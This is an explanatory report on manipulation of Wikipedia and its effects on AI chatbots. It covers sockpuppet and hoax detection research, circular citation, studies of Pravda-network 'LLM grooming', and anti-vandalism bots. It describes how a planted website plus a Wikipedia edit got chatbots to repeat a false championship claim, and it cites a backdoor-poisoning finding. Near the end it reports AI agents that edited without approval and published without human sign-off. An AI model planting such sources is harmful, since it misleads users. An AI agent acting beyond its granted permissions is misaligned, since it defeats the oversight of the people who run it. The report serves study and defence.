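As with the retracted papers, patrollers checking new edits had little to catch, because most of these edits were acceptable on their own. A new article on a small company, a sentence about a politician's past or a translated biography gives no obvious reason for a revert. The bad faith was visible only across many edits, and few volunteers compare edits from dozens of accounts without a reason.

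These campaigns also tend to end suddenly. Editors mostly judge vandals' edits one at a time, but after discovering a sockpuppet network they can remove hundreds of pages within days. Removing the pages helps AI products that read live pages, but not models already trained on the old text.

Exposure does not always stop the person responsible. Wikipedia's long-term abuse page lists a hoaxer active since 2014. Administrators locked the hoaxer's account on all Wikimedia sites in 2016, but the hoaxer kept editing without an account, adding fake or misrepresented references. Another entry describes someone who has used more than a dozen sockpuppets to promote the same little-known artist since December 2006.

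### Teaching software to find sockpuppets

Most research on sockpuppets concerns comment sections and forums, not encyclopedias. Kumar (2017), in *Characterization and Detection of Malicious Behavior on the Web*, studied nine online discussion communities and sorted pairs of sockpuppet accounts in two ways. "Pretenders" use different names to pass as different people, while non-pretenders make little effort to hide the connection. "Supporters" back up the other account's arguments, and "dissenters" argue against them.

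Pretenders made up 74% of supporters, 70% of accounts that neither supported nor opposed the other account, and 58% of dissenters. This fits the idea that people disguise an account when they want it to look like an independent ally, though the difference between supporters and neutral accounts is small.

*Antisocial Behavior on the Web* (Kumar, Cheng and Leskovec, 2017) summarises studies of Wikipedia, forums and social networks. Deceptive accounts with the same owner tend to be active at similar times and to write in similar ways, and a classifier can use these similarities. Kumar's classifier used features of how an account posts, how the community responds to it and what it writes.

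*An Army of Me*, the 2017 conference paper on this work, reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.68 at identifying whether a single account was a sockpuppet and 0.91 at identifying whether two accounts belonged to the same person. A single sockpuppet looks much like any other account, so most of the evidence comes from its similarity to another account run by the same person.

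A classifier with an AUC of 0.91 is not accurate enough to search a whole site. The Wikimedia projects have 273,000 editors a month, which makes about 37 billion possible pairs of accounts. Even if the classifier wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in 1,000, it would produce 37 million false matches. It is more useful for comparing an account already under suspicion with, say, the 50 others that edited the same pages. Wikipedia's investigators work roughly this way, and some can also see technical data about connections.

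These results are limited evidence about professional campaigns because the researchers had no list of confirmed sockpuppets to train on. They treated accounts as belonging to one person if the accounts repeatedly posted in the same discussion from the same internet address within a short time. Careless operators post this way, but Wiki-PR's freelancers in different places would mostly not have been labelled as sockpuppets, so the classifier would have learned little about people like them. Kumar's thesis lists coordinated groups as a topic for future work.

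In 2013, Solorio, Hasan and Mizan tried to identify Wikipedia sockpuppets from the way editors wrote on discussion pages. Their program got about 69% of 77 cases right, while calling every case a sockpuppet would have scored 53%. Other editors had already reported these cases as suspicious, so the test resembled what an investigator faces. But the method depends on editors writing comments, and most of the later Woodard accounts made small edits, created one article and left, which gives it little to compare.

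Language models probably weaken such methods, because an operator can now have each account write in a different style with almost no effort. Timing, shared connections and an interest in the same obscure pages are harder to disguise, and these signs exposed most of the 2026 accounts.

### The campaigns nobody has found

Researchers and journalists can study only campaigns that have been exposed, and these are unlikely to be typical. Suppose each account has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that leads investigators to the whole group. A group of 10 accounts has about a 10% chance of exposure in a year, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If groups of both sizes were equally common, the large ones would make up about nine-tenths of those found each year.

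The record is also biased in the other direction. The great majority of the 28,000 known sockmasters never made the news, and many were probably small operators whom editors blocked quickly. The famous cases therefore exaggerate how long a typical detected sockpuppet lasts, and they provide very little evidence about undetected ones. Nobody can calculate an average survival time for organised campaigns from cases selected by news coverage.

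How people found these campaigns is more informative than how long the campaigns lasted. Angry customers exposed Orangemoody and helped to confirm who was behind Wiki-PR's accounts. Two administrators caught the French firms by posing as customers. Inside sources led to the Portland story, a novelist found the Zhemao hoaxes, and the Woodard network grew too large to overlook. Routine checking of new edits played a small part in most of these cases.

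A marketing firm that sells mentions in AI answers has customers who might complain, unlike someone who poisons a page on their own behalf. This business already exists, and Zhang and colleagues cite marketers who say that writing for AI systems raises their clients' profits. Their study also found that deep-research agents return to the same few editable pages for many questions. A group selling mentions may therefore need only a handful of well-placed comments, which leave investigators far fewer traces than several thousand articles.

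Such groups seem to have been at work before anyone looked for them. After an early version of the study became public, several online communities reported that people had targeted them with posts meant to influence AI answers. One of these, a Reddit forum on medical supplements, changed how it moderates posts.

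## False claims with real-looking citations

Someone can make a claim look independently supported when its sources all trace back to one author or to the claim itself. This is called circular citation, and it resembles sockpuppetry, in which one person poses as several editors. An editor who clicks on the reference can easily miss the problem, because the cited page is real and supports the claim. An AI system that retrieves both the Wikipedia article and the cited page may treat them as confirming each other.

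### How one source becomes several

Suppose the person who made up the lighthouse's closure first sets up a small local-history website describing the 1962 fire, then adds the sentence to Wikipedia with a link to that website. A travel site later copies the Wikipedia article. A chatbot that looks up the lighthouse now finds three pages that agree, all based on one person's invention.

The copies should not make the claim more believable. Suppose the odds that the lighthouse closed in 1962 are 1 to 20 before anyone looks it up, and that a source is ten times as likely to report the closure if it happened as if it didn't. One source brings the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A second, independent source would bring them to 5 to 1, or 83%. But a page copied from the first would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, so the probability stays at 33%. Anyone who counts pages without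 checking where their claims came from will be far too confident.

Circular citation can also start on Wikipedia, without anyone planning it. Eric Randall described a case in The New Yorker in 2014. In July 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers and a University of Chicago book used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 newspaper story as evidence for it.

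Dates can expose a case like the coati's, because no use of the name is older than the edit. They help less when someone writes the outside page first, because the source then predates the Wikipedia sentence.

### An invented card-game champion

The security engineer Ron Stoner tested the planted-source version on 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that, as far as Stoner knew, had no world championship. Stoner registered a website for about $12, posted a press release there announcing that Stoner had won the title, and added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited only that website. This took about twenty minutes. Stoner then asked a few AI models who the champion was and reports that several leading ones repeated the false claim. In the text of the post, Stoner doesn't name those models or say whether any others rejected the claim, so the test can't be used to compare products.

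The edit had been live since early 2025, according to Stoner, and somebody removed it within minutes of the post's publication because its author had confessed. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language* (2026) is dated 29 April, so the false paragraph probably stood for more than a year, long enough to be in a dozen or so monthly snapshots.

One success shows that the method can work, but not how often. Stoner tried only one claim, and it was an easy one. Stoner guessed that the whole internet had about ten meaningful sources on the question, and none of them contradicted the claim. The question also presupposed that there was a champion. A false claim about a subject with thousands of accurate pages would face much more competition.

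The test also can't show whether the Wikipedia edit made any difference, because the card-game website might have been enough by itself. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who made up a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and described it only on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim, but Claude did not. A day is too short for the page to have got into training data, so these products must have found it by searching.

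To find out, a researcher would need to invent several dozen harmless facts, put some only on a new website, some only on Wikipedia, some on both and some nowhere, and ask each model about all of them many times. The unpublished facts would serve as a comparison group, because models sometimes make up an answer to a question that assumes something false. The Wikipedia part raises the ethical objection that stopped Carlini and colleagues from planting false edits.

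Stoner also argues that an edit that survives long enough ends up in every leading model trained afterwards. The test covered only answers based on web searches, so it didn't examine this claim.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets, is the best-known suspected attempt to do something like this on a large scale. Châtelet (2025), in *Exposing Pravda*, dates its launch to 2014 and says that French investigators linked it to an IT business in Crimea. The sites copy and translate nearly all their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, so one Telegram post can turn into what look like news reports in many countries.

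The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to these sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025, reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together 79% of the total. English Wikipedia had 133.

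These figures count links, not false statements, and the investigation doesn't identify who added them. Many of the links supported biographies or chronologies of the war. The Ukrainian pages included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. DFRLab treats similar biographies in several languages as a sign of coordination, but Wikipedia's volunteers often translate articles and keep the references. Some of the links may well be planted, but others probably come from editors who searched for a local news story and didn't recognise the site.

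The investigators also ran what they call a simple test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. None of the four warned users about the network or refused to direct them to it, even though the chatbots' own sources included reports exposing it. Gemini repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected a plan for military aid to Ukraine. In their published account, the investigators don't say how many questions they asked or trace any claim from a Pravda site through Wikipedia to a chatbot's answer, so the idea that the Wikipedia links caused the chatbots' answers is a guess.

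### One organisation, 437 links

Researchers at the British think tank Demos looked more directly at how a single source can pass for many. They studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the EU have sanctioned it. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

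They put the questions to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral and collected 3,000 answers. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. All five models cited the Foundation favourably at least once.

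Carl Miller, who led the research, reports in his summary *AI Manipulation* (2026) that the answers cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links on a set of sites that support one another. He calls this "synthetic laundering". It is circular citation without Wikipedia, and blocking the Foundation's own website would leave much of its material in place.

The 16.6% figure does not describe what an ordinary user would see. Every question came from the Foundation's articles, and few people ask a chatbot about corpses in sausages unless they have already come across the story. Some of the models were also small or old. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the version tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers and had been retired. Mistral said that its finished product has safeguards that the raw model lacks.

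### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of good sources

In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) links this to an earlier warning from the research group American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. Flooding the web with text so that language models will learn it or find it became known as "LLM grooming."

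*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation based on data voids, which are topics on which a search turns up few good sources. If only Pravda sites cover a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot asked about it will find Pravda sites, whether or not anyone intended that. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

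The researchers used 13 questions, of which five came from NewsGuard, three were about broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and five were about very specific claims found in Pravda stories. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question eight times, four from Britain and four from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four did both.

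The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists 34 links, all from answers to five of the 13 questions. Copilot supplied 28 of them, and for three questions it linked to Pravda every time. None of the 96 answers to the broad questions linked to it. A shortage of good sources would produce this pattern, but three broad questions are very few for a comparison, even with each asked 32 times.

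Gemini's results in the same data are puzzling under both explanations. It gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to a Pravda site. Those answers may have come from other websites or from training, or Gemini may have made them up, and counting links is not enough to determine which. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out invention.

Later studies used more questions or looked for data voids. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an automated system that wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press barely mentions.

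| Study | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, both broad and specific | 5% |
| Miller | Claims from one organisation's articles | 16.6% |
| GDI | Known data voids | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda themes | Under 10% |

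Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer goes on to cast doubt on it. For example, when asked whether Russia had captured a certain village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. These make up about 20% and 34% of all their answers on false or contested claims.

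Even these lower figures are well above the rate across the 6,000 questions, which was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The two models and the questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the direction of the difference supports Alyukov and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots are most likely to repeat false claims on subjects nobody else has written about. Most users will therefore rarely see such claims, but an average over thousands of questions can hide a few topics on which a chatbot is usually wrong.

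That argument explains when false text succeeds but leaves open why somebody published it. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. They can also create them. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. No reliable source could have covered misconduct that never happened, so at first the only information about it came from the people who had invented it, as with Stoner's championship.

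Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not the mainstream press has covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Their argument is only weak evidence against intent, because automatic copying takes very little effort and a network that publishes everything will fill data voids along with the rest.

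### Evidence that would separate the two

The disagreement is partly about motive, which chatbot answers can't reveal. Leaked instructions or payments could. Whether flooding the web works any better than simply being the only source is easier to test:

- **Turn off web search.** If planted text has changed a model through training, the model should repeat the claim from memory, and a similar model trained before the text appeared should not.
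- **Wait for a good source.** Researchers could ask the same question every day before and after a news agency publishes a fact-check. If the false answers stop while the Pravda pages stay up, the lack of good sources was the main cause.
- **Vary the number of copies.** Among claims with equally little reliable coverage, some appear on two sites and others on a hundred. If chatbots repeat the second kind more often, flooding adds something of its own.
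- **Take the sites away.** GDI tried this on Claude by excluding 191 sites from its searches. The number of answers in which those sites turned up fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but about as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a real effect in either direction.

Nobody has yet managed the first test for the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive, rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. But the large open model the researchers used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of those pages existed.

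They tried older propaganda instead, giving the model the first sentence of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages, so being in the archive is clearly not enough for a text to be reproduced. Even reciting the RT article when given its opening doesn't show that the model would assert the article's claims in answer to a question.

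DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, citing a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model. That finding does not cover disputed claims about a heavily reported war.

Much of the evidence about the Wikipedia links is already public. CheckFirst has published its data, and each page's revision history shows which account added a link and when. If new accounts that did little else added most of the 1,907 links, in several languages and within a few days of each other, that would suggest a campaign. If long-standing editors added them one at a time while writing about local events, they more likely had trouble finding good sources. Someone would also have to check whether the sentences that cite the links are true, because false ones need to be removed rather than given a better source.

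## How bots and patrollers detect bad edits

Checking a claim against its source takes minutes, and English Wikipedia receives more than one edit a second. Software therefore scans nearly every edit, while people look at some and fact-check only a few.

At 10:00 on a Monday, someone in the lighthouse example submits the sentence about the 1962 closure. Edit filters test the text before the site saves it, and a bot called ClueBot NG scores it seconds later. Volunteers who follow the list of recent changes may see it over the next few minutes. After that, its removal depends on an editor who watches the article or a reader who knows that the lighthouse is still in use.

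These automated checks use the wording and size of the edit and the record of the account behind it, which often lets them catch an obscenity. They don't compare the sentence with evidence about the lighthouse, so they seldom catch a wrong date.

### Edit filters

An edit filter is a rule that volunteers write and the software applies when someone tries to publish. A rule might check the account's age, the amount of text removed and the presence of certain words or links. If an edit meets all the conditions, the software can log it, warn the editor, mark it for patrollers or refuse to save it. A separate blocklist stops links to websites that spammers have used.

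Filters work best against damage that repeats. Once pupils have pasted the same insult into 20 articles, a volunteer can write a rule that blocks further copies. But nobody could have written a rule in advance to catch a single false date, such as 1962 for the year a lighthouse closed, and a rule broad enough to block every date change would also block thousands of corrections.

A filter checks an edit against conditions instead of giving it a score, so there is no single threshold, and its false alarms depend on how carefully somebody wrote the rule. A filter's catch rate is also hard to compare with a bot's, because a refused edit never becomes a revision and so doesn't appear in studies of reverts. The revert times that Carlini and colleagues collected cover only edits that the filters let through.

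### ClueBot NG and the cost of false alarms

ClueBot NG has patrolled English Wikipedia since late 2010. Its core is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case edits that people had labelled as vandalism or not. The network scores an edit using features such as the words added and the editor's record. The bot reverts edits that score above a cut-off.

To set the cut-off, the operators first decide the highest false-positive rate they will accept, meaning the share of good edits the bot reverts by mistake. They then choose a cut-off that stays within that limit. During the bot's trial, the limit was 0.25%. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of the operators defends this rate as generally accepted in exchange for eliminating over 50% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, at which they estimated that the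 bot catches about 40% of vandalism.

The 0.25% limit is the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly revert. The share of its reverts that are mistakes is much larger, because good edits far outnumber vandalism. An editor in the trial discussion took the limit to be this second share. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 edits are vandalism. At the limit, the bot wrongly reverts about 24 of the 9,500 good edits. If it also catches half of the vandalism, or 250 edits, about one in 11 of its reverts is a mistake.

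| False-positive limit | Catch rate given by the operators | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 275 | 95 | 26% |
| 0.25% | Just over 50% | 250 | 24 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Loosening the false-positive limit from 0.1% to 1% would let the bot catch 75 more bad edits, but it would also revert about 85 more good ones. English Wikipedia averaged nearly 4.5 million non-bot edits a month in 2025, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*. If 5% of those were vandalism, a bot that checked them all with a 1% limit would revert more than 40,000 good edits a month.

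The problem gets worse as vandalism gets rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 edits were vandalism, a fifth of the bot's reverts would be mistakes even at the 0.1% limit. A bot that acts alone therefore needs a very high cut-off and has to leave most doubtful edits to people.

The bot normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, as the editor in the trial discussion had asked. This limit protects people whose good edits the bot has misjudged, but it also means that a human has to deal with a vandal who puts the text back.

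The 40% catch rate is an average over all kinds of vandalism, most of it crude. According to the operator, most of the edits that the bot wrongly reverts are poor in some way and share traits with vandalism. A neat, grammatical sentence about a lighthouse closing in 1962 has few such traits, so the bot would probably not revert it.

### Revert-risk models

Newer classifiers estimate how likely it is that someone will revert an edit. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, describe one that they trained on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022. It works in three steps:

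- Software compares the article before and after the edit and picks out the text that the editor inserted, removed or changed.
- Four language models score the inserted, removed and changed text and the page title.
- A final classifier combines those scores with the size of the edit, the language and the number of references, tables and other elements affected. Some versions also use information about the editor.

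The training examples come from what editors did, so the model learns to predict which edits will be reverted rather than which are false. A model trained on the edits in Magnus's experiment would have treated half of the planted fibs as examples of acceptable editing, because editors had left them in place.

Trokhymovych and colleagues removed edit wars from the training data, because many of the reverted edits in them are honest attempts to remove vandalism. They also left out edits that create new pages, so the model does not cover hoax articles. They trained some versions only on edits by people who had not logged in, aiming to reduce bias against newcomers, because earlier research had linked automated rejection to the loss of new editors.

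Patrollers can also use scores to choose which edits to read, and the threshold can then be far lower. The Wikimedia Foundation's older system, ORES, scored edits using lists of bad and informal words together with data about the page and the editor. According to the Foundation's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, patrollers who read only the edits that its English Wikipedia model scores above 0.148 can skip 74.3% of all edits and still see 90.8% of the damaging ones.

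In the earlier example of 10,000 edits, patrollers would read 2,570 and find 454 of the 500 bad ones. More than four in five of the edits they read would be good. A patroller can dismiss those at a glance, but a bot with the same threshold would revert over 2,000 good edits.

### Automoderator

Automoderator is a Foundation tool that reverts any edit with a revert-risk score above a threshold. Each language community decides whether to use it and chooses the threshold. It has replaced a volunteer's bot on Spanish Wikipedia, while English Wikipedia still uses ClueBot NG.

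The Foundation estimated that about 10% of the tool's reverts are mistakes at a threshold of 0.65, and about 1% at a threshold of 0.87. These rates can't be compared directly with ClueBot NG's 0.1%, which is a share of good edits, not of reverts.

The estimate came from Indonesian Wikipedia and didn't transfer well to Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary. Foundation staff applied the 0.87 threshold to 4,508 edits made there during one week in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, compared with about 32 for the site's existing bot. But people and bots together had reverted only 509. Even if Automoderator had caught all 509, at least 70 of its reverts, or 12%, would have undone edits that no one else had reverted.

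Some of those 70 could have been bad edits that nobody noticed, but somebody would have to read the edits to be sure. The Foundation's product manager doubted that the site's editors were missing many, and took the result as a sign that each wiki needs its own threshold.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable communities to configure automated reversion of bad edits* reports that volunteers on Romanian Wikipedia reviewed edits that had scored at least 0.93 and would have reverted only 52% to 53% of them. The volunteer who organised the review later realised that a bot had already removed bad edits from the sample. With edits taken straight from the list of recent changes, the highest share they would have reverted was about 70%.

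In 2026, the same volunteer objected that a 1% error rate was unrealistic and that the rate on Romanian Wikipedia was much higher, even at a threshold of 0.95. A member of the Foundation's staff then calculated a rate of 1.7% there by counting bot reverts that a third person had later undone. The two views may be compatible, because this count excludes mistaken reverts that nobody undid.

One of the Wikimedia Foundation's planned tests of Automoderator also leaves out slow cases. To find out whether the tool reduces readers' exposure to vandalism, the Foundation proposed counting an edit as vandalism only if it came from someone with fewer than 15 edits who had started editing less than 48 hours before, and if another editor reverted it within 12 hours. That definition suits a tool for obvious damage, but it would exclude the fifth of Cobb's cases that lasted more than a day and any edit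 from a sockpuppet with a long history.

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a similar model for the Wikidata database, warns that people could use the public code and data to design edits that escape detection. Publishing these models also lets outsiders test them, as the Romanian volunteers did.

### Patrollers, watchlists and readers

Patrollers work through Wikipedia's list of recent changes as the edits arrive. Programs such as Huggle show the old and new text together and let a patroller revert an edit and warn its author with one click. An administrator may block someone who keeps making bad edits after several warnings.

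At 4.5 million edits a month, about 1.7 arrive every second. If each check took 30 seconds, about 50 people would have to be working at all times to check every edit. Using ORES to skip low-scoring edits would reduce this to about 13. If each check took five minutes, enough to open a source and read it, checking even the shorter list would take about 130 people. Patrollers therefore have to concentrate on problems they can recognise quickly.

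Editors can add any article to a private watchlist and see when it changes. Checks made this way are slower but often better informed, because people tend to watch subjects they know and so are more likely to notice a wrong date. If someone changes a date in an article about a lighthouse, a local historian who watches the article could still find the edit hours later, after it has dropped out of the latest changes.

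The weakness of watchlists is their uneven coverage. Well-known articles may have hundreds of watchers, while others have none, or only watchers who stopped editing years ago. Wikipedia restricts the list of unwatched pages to administrators so that vandals can't use it to find targets.

If nobody with the article on their watchlist reacts, the false sentence stays until a reader recognises the mistake and corrects it. The page doesn't mark the sentence as new, so the reader has to know something about the subject already to spot the mistake.

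ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time, which made it possible to measure how much the bot adds to these human checks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared reverts during these outages with reverts at other times. With the bot down, the time taken to revert edits almost doubled. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually reverted the remaining bad edits too.

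People could therefore do the bot's work, but much more slowly. There were four separate outages, so an unusual week is less likely to explain the result. The doubling matters most to AI products that read live pages, which would find crude vandalism for about twice as long. It would matter much less for copies of the whole site, where most of the false text is old text that the bot has already missed.

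The study can't show how the outages affected plausible falsehoods that nobody reverted. Patrollers who had to remove obscenities by hand may have had less time to check doubtful dates. If so, the bot also indirectly helps patrollers catch bad edits that it can't detect itself.

Smaller Wikipedias can lose a bot for much longer. In early 2026, the Foundation's list of volunteer-run bots on nine sites still included the Bulgarian bot, which had not run since August 2025, and a Portuguese bot that seemed to have been inactive since 2020. Staff discovered this only when they tried to compare the bots with Automoderator.

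### New articles and the hoax test

Patrollers also review new articles, usually within an hour. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, patrollers flagged 12,901 hoaxes and missed 2,692, a miss rate of about 17%. These counts include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so the true miss rate was higher.

Many of those hoaxes appeared before English Wikipedia tightened its rules in 2018. Most people now need an account at least four days old with ten edits to publish a new article directly. Of the hoaxes that patrollers caught, 60% came from accounts less than an hour old, so this rule would stop many of them. Wikipedia also asks search engines not to list a new article until a patroller has approved it or 90 days have passed. This keeps many new hoaxes out of answers that rely on web search, but not out of copies of the whole site.

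Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people can recognise a hoax from its text. They chose 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, and matched them with 64 real articles of similar length and layout. Paid online workers saw a hoax next to a real article and had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right in 66% of 3,200 judgements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier was right for 86% of the same pairs.

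The classifier did better because it had information that the workers could not see. When the researchers limited it to visible features such as length and the number of links, it scored 47%, about the same as guessing. This was to be expected, since they had matched the articles on those features. The rest of its advantage came from three kinds of evidence:

- **Links.** The articles that a real article links to tend to link to one another as well. Articles linked from a hoax have less to do with each other.
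- **Prior mentions.** Other Wikipedia articles had mentioned 60% of real subjects before they got their own article, compared with 40% of successful hoaxes. The first mention of a hoax was also more likely to date from the hour before its creation and to come from someone who had not logged in. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these people were the hoaxers themselves.
- **The creator's history.** About 3% of real articles came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes.

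The workers tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes they saw were generally longer than the real articles. In pairs that included a short, clumsily worded article about DXMM, a real radio station in the Philippines, they chose correctly only 31% of the time. Patrollers should do better than the workers because they can search the web and check references, so the 66% is a better guide to how a casual reader would do.

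When judging single articles, the classifier was right 92% of the time in a test where half the articles were hoaxes, but if hoaxes were rare, most of the articles it flagged would be real. Suppose one article in 1,000 is a hoax and the classifier misjudges 8% of hoaxes and 8% of real articles. In every 100,000 articles, it would flag 92 hoaxes and nearly 8,000 real articles.

Such a list is useless for automatic deletion, but people can still use it to decide where to look. When Kumar and colleagues ran the classifier over Wikipedia's history, it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article, which had been up for 6 years and 11 months.

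Most of this evidence is missing when someone adds one false fact to an established article. The page about the lighthouse has an experienced creator, a normal set of links and years of mentions elsewhere. An editor can check only the account that added the sentence and any source the sentence cites.

### Connecting accounts

Any editor can look up what else an account has done, but showing that different accounts belong to one person takes a formal procedure. An editor opens a public case page, called a sockpuppet investigation, and lists edits that suggest a connection, such as edits in which two accounts restore the same deleted paragraph or use the same unusual phrase.

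If this evidence is good enough, one of a small group of vetted volunteers can use CheckUser, a tool that shows the network (IP) addresses and browser details behind an account's recent activity. An administrator then weighs the technical evidence and the editing pattern and decides whether to block the accounts.

A technical match doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person, because two students in the same dormitory may share an IP address and use the same browser. One person who edits both from home and through a proxy may also look like two people. Wikipedia keeps the data for only about 90 days, so investigators have to rely on public edits when they compare a new account with one that stopped editing last year. To protect privacy, the rules also forbid volunteers from searching accounts without a specific reason. CheckUser is therefore good for confirming a suspicion but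 can't be used to scan the site for unknown networks of accounts.

Until late 2025, English Wikipedia publicly displayed the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. Such an editor now gets a temporary account, and a browser cookie links their later edits to it. The public sees only the account's name, but experienced patrollers can get access to the IP address.

Wikipedia now identifies logged-out editors publicly by a temporary name tied to a cookie instead of by their IP address. This makes some detection easier, because the name stays the same when a laptop moves from home to a café. However, someone who clears the cookie gets a new name, and fewer people can see when two names share an address. Outside investigators lose the most, because journalists could once trace a flattering edit to a company or a parliament from its IP address alone and now need help from someone with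 access.

### When an AI makes the edit

A language model can produce long, tidy text with links and footnotes in seconds, so an article's appearance is now even weaker evidence of honest work. English Wikipedia restricted the use of such models on 20 March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), the policy prohibits editors from using them to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest copyedits to their own writing and to help with translations.

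The restriction lets editors remove AI-written text without proving it wrong. It will do less to stop someone who sets out to deceive, because editors still have to recognise the text as AI-written and the person has no reason to admit it.

Shortly before the policy took effect, editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been adding to articles and writing new ones. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed "Long Bets, Constitutional AI, Scalable Oversight" among its articles. The last two cover methods for making AI systems safer. The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, the technology chief of a financial firm, said he had thought important material was missing from Wikipedia. According to the agent's blog, it was told to edit Wikipedia but chose the subjects itself and published without human approval.

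Wikipedia blocked the agent because it ran as a bot without the required approval, not because it had added anything false. According to its blog, the edits were accurate and properly cited, and went on for weeks before anyone objected. One editor tried to stop the agent with text meant to shut down any agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models, but this didn't work. If an account with "Assist" in its name could edit for weeks, an agent with a less revealing name and a slower pace could probably last longer.

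In a larger case, the Wikimedia Foundation announced on 5 October 2026 that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The fuller quotations in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) show that none of the edits were on pages that general readers see. Almost all were tests in practice areas called sandboxes. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation believes the agents meant to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the agents tried to edit Wikipedia pages, which could be misread as an attack on articles. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

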